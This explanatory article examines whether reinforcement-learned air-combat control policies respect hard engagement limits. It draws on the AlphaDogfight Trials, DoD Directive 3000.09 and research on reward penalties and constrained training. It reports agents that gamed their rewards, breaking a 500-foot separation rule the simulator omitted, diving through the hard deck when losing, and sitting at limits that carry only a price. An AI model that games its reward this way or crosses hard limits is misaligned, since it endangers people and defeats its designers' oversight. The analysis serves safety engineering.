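# Whether Learned Control Policies Respect Hard Engagement Limits

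## Hard engagement limits and learned policies

An engagement limit is a preset rule that restricts where, when, how close, at which targets or on whose authority a weapon system may manoeuvre or fire. In practice combat, training rules keep fighter pilots at least 500 feet from the other aircraft and cap the angle at which they may take a gun shot. In war, pilots also have a permitted area, a set of lawful targets and orders about who may authorise a weapon's release. Since 2020, developers of combat software have had to deal with these rules too. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran simulated dogfights between neural networks in its AlphaDogfight Trials, and its Air Combat Evolution programme later had such networks fly a modified F-16.

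Networks like these are learned policies, functions that map what a system observes to what it does. Engineers train them instead of writing them by hand, so nobody programs in a rule such as "stay above 5,000 feet." Whether the aircraft stays above that altitude depends on the network's training and on any other software or people between the network and the control surfaces.

### Learning from simulated dogfights

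Engineers usually train such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Reward is a number the training environment returns for each step or outcome.

In a simulated gun fight between two F-16s, the simulator sends the policy an observation several times a second. The observation is a list of numbers for the aircraft's own altitude, speed and attitude and for the opponent's position and motion. The policy's neural network converts the list into an action, meaning settings for stick, rudder and throttle. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward a fraction of a second and returns the next observation and a reward. The reward may be zero for most of the fight, with +1 at the end for a kill and −1 for a loss. Such infrequent rewards make learning slow, so designers often add small rewards along the way, for instance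 for getting behind the opponent. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) call this reward shaping in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. Over a very large number of fights, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more likely.

What the algorithm tries to maximise is an expected, discounted total:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

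Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This matters for limits. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty five seconds away counts for about 61% of its face value, and a penalty thirty seconds away for about 5%. A dive that will end below the permitted altitude half a minute from now is nearly free at the moment the policy begins it. (The discount shrinks a distant kill just as much, so it does not always favour the dive.)

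Many of the algorithms are also model-free. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* that a model-free algorithm has no description of how actions change the state of the world and must learn from past interactions. In practice, it learns about the ground by repeatedly flying into it in simulation. Several popular algorithms produce a probability distribution over actions instead of a single choice, and they add a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out so that exploration continues. A very bad action then becomes very unlikely, but its probability seldom reaches exactly zero.

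Programmers wrote older simulated opponents as scripts, such as behaviour trees, in which named conditions switch the aircraft from one manoeuvre to another. An inspector can find the line in a script that checks altitude and see what happens when the check fails. Gorton and colleagues note that the rationale for a neural network's actions is implicit. The network has no such line, so an inspector mostly has to watch how it flies the aircraft.

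### Three kinds of limit

Some limits concern the aircraft's own state. The best known is the hard deck, an altitude that pilots treat as the ground in a practice fight, so going below it counts as a loss. A geofence sets a horizontal boundary, and a cap on g-load protects the airframe and anyone aboard. These limits are the easiest to check because the aircraft can measure all the quantities itself, but checking their present values is not enough. An F-16 flying straight down at 400 knots needs roughly 1,600 to 1,800 feet to pull out at nine g. If it is 1,000 feet above the hard deck, it is still within the limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. Engineers therefore work with the safe set, the states from which the system can still be kept inside its limits for all later time.

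Other limits depend on where other aircraft are, such as the 500-foot separation rule and the requirement for a clear line of fire, with no friendly aircraft beyond the target. Civil aviation has a counterpart in separation assurance, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart, and Razzaghi and colleagues list it among the fields where researchers have applied reinforcement learning. These limits are difficult because the learned policy controls only one of the aircraft involved. Two fighters meeting head-on at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, so they close the last 500 feet in under four tenths of a second. If the other pilot turns the wrong way late enough, no command from the learned policy will keep them 500 feet apart.

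Limits on firing specify what the system may shoot at (combat aircraft but not airliners, for example), during which hours or phase of an operation, and on whose authority. A clock is enough to check the time window, and human authorisation is a signal that has either arrived or not. Target class is harder to check because no instrument measures it directly. The system has to infer it from radar returns, images or transponder codes, so software that applies the rule perfectly can still fire at the wrong target if the inferred class is wrong.

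### Few violations, or none possible

A hard limit, such as the ground, is one that the system may never cross, while a soft limit is one that it may cross with a penalty. A preferred fuel reserve is usually soft, since a pilot will dip into it to win a fight and accept a thinner margin on the way home.

A limit that is absolute under the contest rules can be only a penalty in training. Suppose the simulator ends a fight with a reward of −1 when the aircraft drops below the hard deck, and also with −1 when the opponent shoots it down. The contest's scorers treat dropping below the deck as a crash, but a policy that is about to lose anyway gets no extra penalty for diving through it. Raising the penalty to 10 makes the dive rarer, but the violation is still weighed against other rewards rather than ruled out.

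The claim that a policy averages few violations is much weaker than the claim that it cannot violate the limit. Let cₜ be 1 at any time step when the aircraft is across the limit and 0 otherwise. The first claim means that the expected total, E[Σcₜ], stays below some small number, which can be true even if some individual flights end in disaster. The second means that cₜ = 0 at every step of every flight, from every permitted starting point and against anything an opponent might do.

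Testing can support a claim about a policy's average violation rate, but only within limits. If a policy flies 300 independent fights without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% of fights, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rates measured per time step can be much lower than rates per fight. A five-minute fight at ten decisions a second has 3,000 steps, so a policy that crosses a limit in one step out of 10,000 would do so at least once in about 26% of fights if the violations were independent. Real violations come in clusters, because an aircraft below the deck stays there for a while, so the share of fights would be lower. A violation rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per step, per fight or per flight.

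Averages are also unreliable in combat because they depend on which opponents the testers chose. An adversary who learns that a policy flies badly near the altitude floor will deliberately force the fight down there, and the rate measured in testing will no longer apply.

Testing alone cannot establish that a violation is impossible. That requires an argument from how the system works, which always rests on assumptions, such as that the aircraft responds as its mathematical model predicts, that the altimeter is accurate, and that the other aircraft cannot turn harder than an assumed maximum. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions do, but it is still far stronger than an average over tests because engineers can write the assumptions down and challenge each one.

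### Where a limit can go

Engineers can build a limit into the reward or the training problem, enforce it with a wrapper outside the policy, or rely on a human who can intervene.

The simplest way to build the limit into training is to penalise violations in the reward. Gorton and colleagues also describe multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a separate reward for each aim. They give the example of a fighter pilot who must weigh safety against careful use of sensors, fuel and other resources. Constrained training instead maximises reward while keeping a separate measure, such as the number of violations, below a ceiling. Including the limit in training lets it shape how the policy flies throughout. A policy trained with an altitude floor can learn to enter fights with height to spare, whereas a policy whose floor is enforced only from outside gets no training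 signal to do so. The drawback is that the formula above is an expectation, so the trained policy only tends to respect the limit.

A wrapper is any software outside the policy that checks and can change its commands. The two main kinds are shields, which remove or replace discrete actions that a rule forbids, and run-time assurance, which monitors a moving system and overrides or blends its commands before it crosses a limit. The idea predates machine learning. For example, the F-16's flight computer limits the aircraft to about nine g, however hard the pilot pulls. Wrappers can also help with certification. Razzaghi and colleagues list certifying systems with a neural network in the loop among the technical gaps in applying reinforcement learning to aviation, and a short checking program is much easier for a regulator to examine than a network with many thousands of weights. But a wrapper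 enforces only the rule that someone has been able to specify, using only the available sensor data.

The human can be a safety pilot aboard a test aircraft, who can disconnect the learned policy, or an operator on the ground, who must approve each shot. How well this works depends mostly on how much time the human has to act. An operator watching an aircraft drift towards a geofence twenty miles away has minutes. A safety pilot in a steep dive loses several hundred feet for each second of hesitation, and the sub-second merge described above leaves no time for a human decision. Human intervention therefore suits approving shots and correcting slow drift, while separation at close range needs either software or a rule that keeps the aircraft further apart from the start.

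These choices can be combined freely, and a cautious test programme will use all of them. For own-state limits, the wrapper looks like the strongest single option because the aircraft measures the quantity directly and the physics is well understood. That advantage shrinks as the limit depends more on other people's behaviour, and it mostly disappears for target class.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that fire without a human's decision at the moment of firing. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense replaced that version in January 2023 with *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged.

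The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A learned policy that flies the aircraft while a human controls the trigger falls outside that definition. Hard decks and 500-foot bubbles therefore fall under training rules and flight-test safety, while the directive concerns the firing limits.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints, all consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot meet these conditions, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the time frame, and the 2023 version explicitly added the geographic area. In engineering terms, the department requires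 both a boundary and a default action at that boundary.

The directive does not prescribe how to build either one. It neither requires contractors to use a wrapper nor sets a permissible violation rate. Its stated purpose includes guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures, which is wording about averages, although the demand about time and area reads like a hard limit. The provision on people is equally open. Systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, objected that the directive could ease the development of such weapons instead of controlling it.

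The text is also due for replacement. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War ninety days to update it and required annual reviews after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) At the time, AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current. The deadline passed in early September, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should check for a later version.

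Human authorisation is the limit most likely to change. Bloomberg News, in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported in June 2026 that the Joint Staff's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes present practice as human-initiated and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current systems and the doctrine's new chapter concerns future ones. The change matters to engineers because a weapon under monitoring acts unless somebody stops it in time, while one that requires a human's order does nothing without it.

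## How the AlphaDogfight agents treated limits

The AlphaDogfight Trials are a convenient test of how learned policies treat limits because the simulator included one of the rules that fighter pilots train under and left out two others. DARPA ran the trials from late 2019 to August 2020 to prepare for its Air Combat Evolution flights. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by four of the laboratory's staff, describes the events.

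### The contest

The eight teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Each team wrote an agent, a program that flies one of the aircraft. The rest of this section mostly covers two agents trained by reinforcement learning, but some others relied on hand-written rules. The first trial used simulated F-15s, as Trevithick (2020) notes in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, and the later ones used the F-16.

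Each agent flew a simulated F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. It could read the state of the fight and set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times per simulated second. It knew the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise.

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An agent did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a narrow cone, 3,000 feet long and about one degree either side of its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

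(3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

and as zero at any other distance. Damage therefore came faster the closer the two aircraft got, and stopped abruptly at 500 feet. A fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, either through gun damage or because the aircraft dropped below a hard deck at 1,000 feet. If both were still flying after 300 seconds, it was a draw. The rules that Pope and colleagues set out include no outcome for a collision.

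Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the AlphaDogfight final in August 2020, beating Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. Its agent, Falco, then won all five rounds against an Air Force F-16 instructor with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gunshots by the agent and none by the pilot.

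The score overstates the agent's skill as a fighter pilot. Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset meant to show him the same information the agent received. But the agent could use its exact data to control the aircraft very finely when aiming, and no pilot or program has perfect information in real combat. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reported that Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, raised the possibility that the agent was "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. The artificial setting matters less for the question of limits, which depends on how the agents behaved under the rules they had.

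### The missing 500-foot bubble

The simulator had neither the 500-foot separation rule nor the 135-degree cap on gunshot angle. Pilots measure the angle from the target's tail, so a shot from directly behind is at 0 degrees and a head-on shot is at 180. Javorsek told Graham Warwick of Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the two limits. Aviation Week's *DARPA* includes this remark among its caveats about the result.

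Falco won most of its fights by breaking engagement limits. It turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while shooting, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The 500-foot separation rule helps prevent accidents, and it also protects pilots in war, who may fly into the debris if they destroy an enemy at very short range.

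Nobody at Heron programmed the head-on attack. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the reward depended mainly on the angle between the agent's nose and its opponent and on the distance between them. Heron trained the agent in a league, where many versions fight one another and the developers keep the winners. As the versions got better at ordinary manoeuvring, more of their fights ended in draws because they struggled to get behind one another. Darcey thinks the versions that opened with a head-on shot then won more often, and Heron picked its entry from the winners.

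The damage formula makes this result unsurprising. Suppose two F-16s fly straight at each other at 400 knots each, with their noses on target. They cross the whole damage zone, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in about 1.9 seconds. At 500 feet they are 0.37 seconds from collision, and a nine-g turn in that time moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. An agent that keeps shooting for as long as it can do damage will therefore pass within tens of feet of its opponent.

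Respecting the 500-foot bubble would have meant giving up most of the damage available in a pass. An aircraft on that course that relied only on its own turn to miss by 500 feet would have to break off at roughly 2,500 feet, after inflicting about 4% of that damage. If the opponent turned away as well, both could wait until about 1,800 feet and inflict about 24%. These figures are only approximate for real fights, since pilots can approach with some sideways offset and an F-16's nose does not point exactly along its path. But the size of the loss explains why selection by wins would favour agents that ignored a distance they had not been asked to keep.

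Banger had years of practice under the 500-foot rule, and he broke it too. He never got a valid shot, so he probably broke mostly the distance limit, and an aircraft that flies straight at another can put both in violation. His training still had some effect. He told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable pulling into a position where he could hit something, or taking the head-on shot, and that "the AI would exploit that". But he did not regard the tactic as a defect, and said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy in combat. The 500-foot rule is a training limit, and breaking it is a fault only when the other aircraft is friendly.

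### The hard deck

The simulation included a hard deck, and an aircraft that crossed it lost the fight. Navy pilots usually set theirs 5,000 feet above the ground, the squadron commander writes in The War Zone, and call a descent through it a "rocks kill". The contest's deck, at 1,000 feet, left much less room for a mistake, but crossing it affected only the score.

The altitude limit did not stop early agents from flying too low. In the trials before the final, Heron's agents were hitting the deck "almost 50% of the time in defensive situations", lead developer Benjamin Bell told Aviation Week. A defensive situation is one in which the opponent already has the better position, often behind, so the figure is not a rate for all fights. Heron has not said how many fights it covers. Diving is a natural escape in a defensive situation because it turns height into speed, and an agent that is already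 losing has little to lose by going too low. Some of the crashes may also have been due to bad flying, since Aviation Week describes agents at the first trial that struggled to control the aircraft at all.

Heron aimed for zero hard-deck losses in the final, but Bell did not explain how the team pursued that goal. Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron had dropped its original learning algorithm in February or March 2020 and largely restarted training with another, and that the pandemic then gave the teams four more months. The goal, the new algorithm and the extra time could each account for part of the improvement.

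The size of the improvement is also uncertain. DeMay and colleagues report the scores of the last day (17–2 and 13–2 in the semi-finals, 16–4 in the final) but do not separate losses to gunfire from losses to the hard deck. The Center for Public Integrity puts Heron's overall record against other agents at 213 kills and 16 deaths. If the deaths include hard-deck losses, as the rules imply, Heron's agent went through the deck in at most 16 of those 229 fights, or 7%. This upper bound covers all fights, so it cannot be compared directly with the 50% for defensive ones. Other agents still had trouble, and one of the four finalists, which the report does not name, crashed three times on the last day.

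Banger had watched the earlier heats and, unlike Falco, could learn during the event. After four quick defeats, he took the fifth fight down towards the deck, an obvious tactic against an agent that hit the ground half the time when defending. The Next Web reported that he dropped to 13,000 feet, where for a few seconds the agent could not get its gun low enough to shoot, while the squadron commander described a long nine-g turning fight "on the deck". DeMay and colleagues mention only aggressive manoeuvring that drew the fight out. These accounts are consistent if the fight began high and descended, but they leave it unclear how long the two aircraft flew close to 1,000 feet.

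Falco stayed above the hard deck and won. "Thankfully we didn't hard-deck," Bell said afterwards, which suggests that Heron had not been sure Falco would stay above it. One fight is weak evidence, because an agent that hit the deck in half of its fights under such pressure would have a 50% chance of surviving any one of them.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

Much more is public about the runner-up, PHANG-MAN, because Pope and colleagues published its design, its reward formulas and a table of its losses. The agent has two levels. The lower level has three neural networks, each of which can fly the aircraft alone. The control-zone policy maneuvers to a position behind the opponent from which the opponent cannot dislodge it. The aggressive shooter favors close, damaging shots, and the conservative shooter gives equal weight to shots across most of the gun's range. At the upper level, a fourth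 network, the policy selector, chooses among the three ten times a second based on the state of the fight. Lockheed trained the three lower policies first, froze them, and then trained the selector. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none.

All four networks had a penalty for low altitude in their reward. With h as height in feet, it was

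r_deck = −4 × [1 − S(h)], where S(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))

The penalty is negligible at 1,400 feet, reaches −2 at 1,300, and is nearly the full −4 at 1,200. Lockheed trained the agent to stay above a floor about 300 feet higher than the real one. Lockheed also started a quarter of the training fights at low altitude, which gave the networks plenty of low-altitude training.

According to the paper, the team included the penalty in the selector's reward to prevent "risky switching combinations" that could take the aircraft too low, even though each lower policy had already learned to avoid the deck by itself. Switching between three policies that each respect a limit can still violate it, because one may leave the aircraft in a dive that another has seldom had to recover from. The selector's training also gave more weight to penalties several seconds away. Lockheed used a discount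 factor of 0.99 at both levels, but the lower policies acted 50 times a second and the selector 10, so a penalty five seconds away kept about 8% of its value for a lower policy and about 61% for the selector.

The selector could still gain more reward than it lost by flying low. Its reward added up to 5 per decision for holding the opponent in the gun's cone and subtracted up to 5 for being in the opponent's cone, so either could outweigh the penalty of 4 for flying low. Only the real deck at 1,000 feet was a hard limit, because reaching it ended the fight.

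Lockheed tested 13 successive versions of its agent, each in 300 fights against three opponents it had also built. The version it sent to the final lost 57 fights, all to gunfire and none by going below the hard deck. With no deck losses in 300 fights, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about 1%. A nearly identical version with one day less training lost three fights to the deck, as did a version whose selector had no deck penalty. These counts are too small to show which design choices helped.

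The 13 versions lost 984 fights in total, 30 of them by going below the 1,000-foot deck. Their opponents did so 86 times, although Lockheed had trained those agents with the same altitude penalty. About 3% of the 3,900 fights ended this way. This is far better than Heron's early figure, but the opponents were all related to the agent under test, and there is no sign that any had learned to drag a fight down to the deck on purpose.

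The control-zone policy received a "too close" penalty within about 800 feet of its opponent, but only when it was behind. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from overshooting and ending up in front, not to prevent collisions. It did not apply in head-on passes, where a collision is most likely. The two shooter policies and the selector had no such penalty, and because the shooters earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, they also learned to attack head-on.

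PHANG-MAN was the more cautious finalist. Against Heron's agent, Falco, it seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet, Pope and colleagues write, while Falco kept closing. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from further away, where each did less damage. It was usually shot down in the first exchange, with Falco close to being shot down too. The Lockheed team suspects a side effect of training, in which it had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to lengthen the fights. This may have taught the agent to prioritize its next position over immediate damage.

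The published reward may be another cause. Its bonus for a shot shrinks sharply below 1,000 feet and is down to about 2% of its full value at 800, assuming the formula in the paper matches the code. The contest's scoring awarded more the closer the aircraft got, down to 500 feet. In a head-on pass at constant speed, about 23% of the available damage lies between 800 and 500 feet, and PHANG-MAN had almost no incentive to collect it. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour that the designer did not intend. Here the unintended behaviour was keeping a kind of stand-off distance, which probably contributed to PHANG-MAN's loss in the final.

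### Omission and cost

The AlphaDogfight trials did not require agents to stay 500 feet apart, so they do not show whether a learned policy can be taught to do so. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that a learned policy gets its limits from the simulator and the reward, and that a rule in neither does not constrain it, however obvious the rule is to a pilot. Competition made this worse, because any agent that happened to keep its distance was at a disadvantage in damage against agents that did not.

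The hard deck shows that attaching a loss to a limit is not enough to keep agents within it. Even with that loss in place, Heron's agents were still hitting the deck in almost half of their defensive fights. Violations became rare only after the teams worked on them deliberately, using altitude penalties, low starting positions and, in Lockheed's case, a great deal more training. That low rate was measured only against the opponents the agents happened to meet.

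Applying the deck's rule to the bubble would also be difficult. When an aircraft goes through the deck, it is clear who lost, but when two aircraft pass at 100 feet, either or both may have caused it. If the pass counted as a loss for both, an agent that was about to lose could fly at its opponent to make it lose too. A rule that blamed only one aircraft would need a way to decide which.

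## Limits built into training

Reward penalties and constrained training both have to counteract the optimiser, which moves a policy towards any limit that has more reward beyond it.

### Why the best permitted behaviour is often on the limit

A limit affects the best policy only when breaking it would improve performance. If an aircraft fights best at 20,000 feet, a hard deck at 5,000 feet does not change its best policy. If performance keeps improving right up to the limit, the best permitted behaviour is at the limit. In AlphaDogfight, for example, the gun's damage per second rose steadily as the range closed to 500 feet. If the contest had included the 500-foot separation rule, the most damaging legal pass would have been at exactly 500 feet.

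No aircraft passes at exactly the distance it aims for. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 feet. A policy that aims for 500 feet then breaks the limit in half of its passes. If it aims for 600 feet, it does so in about 2.3% of them, and at 650 feet in about 0.13%. The gun still does 94% as much damage per second at 650 feet as at 500. But training gives the policy no incentive to accept even that small loss unless it also penalizes violations.

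How much margin the policy keeps depends on the size of the penalty. Let each foot closer add b to the chance of winning, let a violation cost P, and let σ be the standard deviation of the error. The best margin m is the one at which another foot would cost as much as it saves:

b = (P/σ) · φ(m/σ)

Here φ is the standard normal density. The table uses b = 0.0002, so 100 feet is worth two percentage points of win probability.

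| Penalty P (a win is worth 1) | Error σ | Best margin | Passes that break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 ft | 83 ft | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50 ft | 136 ft | 0.33% |
| 10 | 50 ft | 173 ft | 0.027% |
| 1 | 25 ft | 74 ft | 0.15% |

A penalty a hundred times larger only doubles the margin, and no finite penalty brings the violation rate to zero. The policy in the last row flies twice as accurately, so it could keep the old margin of 136 feet and almost never break the limit. But it earns the most reward by moving in to 74 feet, which uses up most of the added accuracy and only halves the violation rate. Real errors tend to include more large misses than a normal distribution does, so the true violation rates would probably be higher.

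A learned flight controller has shown this tendency in simulation. In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024) trained a network to correct a pilot's pitch commands so that a simulated F-16 stayed within limits on load factor, pitch rate and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which causes a stall if it grows too large). They compared it with a classical controller that gradually weakens the pilot's command as the aircraft nears a limit. In the hardest pull, both kept the aircraft inside its limits, but the network used the angle-of-attack limit more aggressively. The benefit of giving up margin was that the network followed the pilot's command more closely for most of the manoeuvre. The comparison covers only three simulated manoeuvres, so it cannot show how often this tendency would lead to a violation.

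### Penalties as prices

A policy trained with a penalty for breaking the limit can still gain by breaking it. Suppose a tactic adds 0.2 to the chance of a win worth 1 and breaks the limit in 10% of fights. With a penalty of P, the tactic adds 0.2 to the average reward and subtracts 0.1 × P, so it raises the reward overall unless P is at least 2, twice the value of a win. If the tactic broke the limit in only 1% of fights, P would have to be at least 20. To choose P well, a designer would need to know which tactics the policy will discover and how much each is worth, and nobody knows that before training.

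The penalty needed to deter a violation also depends on how the fight is going. A policy that is bound to lose gains nothing by avoiding a penalty equal to losing, and even one that still has a chance may do better by breaking the limit. Suppose being shot down and crossing the hard deck each carry a penalty of 1, and a draw is worth 0. A defender with an opponent on its tail will be shot down 90% of the time if it stays high, for an expected reward of −0.9. If it dives, it crosses the deck 50% of the time, is shot down 30% of the time and escapes to a draw the other 20%, for an expected reward of −0.8. The dive has the higher expected reward even though it breaks the limit half the time, and the deck penalty would have to exceed 1.2 to reverse that.

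Discounting makes the dive even more attractive to a policy that is about to be shot, because diving to the deck delays the penalty by a few seconds.

This may be part of why Heron's early agents hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron's engineers did not give the size of their deck penalty in the interviews described earlier, so this is an inference, and bad flying could also be the cause. Bad flying should improve with more training, whereas agents that dive because it increases their reward should keep diving until someone changes the reward.

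Designers can remove a losing agent's incentive to break a limit by penalizing the violation more heavily than defeat. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a two-dimensional simulation of small air battles. Their fighting policy received a reward of between 1 and 2 for a kill and penalties of 2 for being destroyed, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the permitted area. They set the penalty for leaving at 5 so that an agent that destroyed both opponents in a two-against-two training fight and then flew out of bounds would still end with a negative total.

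### How penalties go wrong

The shape of a penalty matters as well as its size. Catak and colleagues penalised excess load factor by the square of the fractional excess, starting at the limit itself. A square grows slowly at first, so an excess of 1% adds a penalty of only 0.0001 before weighting. If each unit of excess x brings a steady gain of b and the penalty is k times x squared, the best choice is x = b/(2k). Raising k makes this excess smaller but never removes it. Their fixed penalties of 400 and 600 did not remove this incentive, because the first applied only when at least two quantities had stayed over their limits for two seconds and the second only when one was 50% over.

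The remedy is to start the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. Catak and colleagues started their angle-of-attack penalty at 90% of the limit to keep the network from getting close to it. Lockheed's altitude penalty, which reached half strength 300 feet above the real deck, worked the same way. The policy can still cross the line where the penalty begins, but that line is now short of the real limit.

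Some designers end the simulated flight at a violation and rely on the lost reward to deter the policy. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator of this type, in which an F-16 flies down a corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long and any contact with the walls resets the environment. This approach failed in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), where flights ended at a stall threshold but the policy did not learn to avoid stalling, and many flights were lost. The researchers then added a penalty for every time step above a set angle of attack and raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer-term planning. With the higher factor, a penalty 500 steps away counts for 61% of its value instead of less than 1%.

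A policy can sometimes score higher by ending the flight early. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a dogfighting reward that subtracts the distance to the opponent at each step. If a policy would lose 0.05 a step for the next 200 steps, crashing now avoids a loss of 10, so the designer has to add a crash penalty larger than that. To close a different loophole, the same reward gives no credit for an opponent destroyed by ramming.

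Penalties can also be too large. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training an agent to return an F-16 to level flight from a dangerous attitude, with a penalty on abrupt control movements. Increasing the penalty's weight made the flying smoother up to a point. Beyond that point, the agent stopped moving the controls because doing so avoided the penalty.

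Selmonaj and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with friendly fire. Their basic reward penalized only the aircraft that fired. When they also gave the victim a penalty of 2, friendly kills fell, but draws rose notably and the agents fought more cautiously. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire could still improve combat performance, and kept the original reward. That is a reasonable choice in a simulator built to explore tactics, but it treats friendly fire as a soft limit, and a hard limit would have meant accepting more draws.

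The same team also tried to train an escape policy by rewarding distance. Agents received 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 km from an opponent. In one variant, they also had to be flying faster than 600 knots. The policy did worse than one trained on penalties alone, and with the speed condition, agents left the permitted area more often. The team attributes this to the small rewards adding up until the penalties mattered less. The size of the training area may also have contributed. It was 30 km on each side, so an aircraft that keeps 13 km from its opponents will often be near an edge. With the team's discount factor of 0.95, the penalty of 5 for crossing that edge sixty steps later counts for only about 0.23, less than the reward for three steps of keeping away.

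In their account of the AlphaDogfight Trials, DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can produce unintended tactics. They add that shaping limits how good the final policy can be, because the designer has already specified part of the solution. They prefer a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves towards the real one, and say that a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. A curriculum helps with unintended tactics, but it does not change the penalty for a violation, which the final version of the task still has to assign.

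### From a price to a ceiling

Constrained training lets the designer specify how many violations are acceptable instead of what each one costs. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, its actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for every violation, and a ceiling d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

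maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J(π) is its expected discounted total of reward and J_C(π) is its expected discounted total of cost. A commander can have an opinion about one violation per hundred fights. Hardly anyone can have an informed opinion about whether a violation should cost 0.4 or 4 units of reward.

Most algorithms turn the ceiling back into a price, but they adjust the price during training. The price is a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the standard form:

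min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J(π) + λ (J_C(π) − d)

The policy tries to make this quantity small by collecting reward and avoiding cost. The multiplier moves the other way, by a simple rule with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

If the policy breaks the limit more often than the ceiling allows, λ rises and the penalty for violations increases. If it breaks the limit less often, λ falls, but never below zero, because a negative λ would reward violations.

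For the pass at 500 feet, suppose the ceiling is 0.01 violations per pass, with the same 50-foot error and the same value for each foot. If 11% of early passes break the limit and η is 1, one update raises λ by 0.1. The updates continue until λ settles at about 0.375. At that value, the best margin is 116 feet and exactly 1% of passes break the limit. The algorithm has found a penalty that the designer would otherwise have had to guess. It has also moved the policy up to the ceiling, because breaking the limit less often would reduce the reward.

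A limit of 0.01 violations per fight still allows about ten violations in 1,000 fights. All ten could come against the one opponent that forces fights down to the minimum altitude.

Achiam and colleagues' definition discounts costs as well as rewards, which loosens the ceiling further. If a violation thirty seconds into a fight counts for only 5% of its value, as in the earlier example, a policy could cross the limit for one step at that point in about one fight in five and still meet a ceiling of 0.01. A ceiling of exactly zero removes this loophole. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the chance of any violation is zero.

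The multiplier also reacts late, rising only after the policy has broken the limit and falling only after the policy has become too cautious. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that multiplier methods can overshoot the constraint and oscillate during training. The deployed policy therefore depends partly on when engineers stopped training. Some variants damp the oscillation by adding terms from classical control that respond to how fast the violations are changing.

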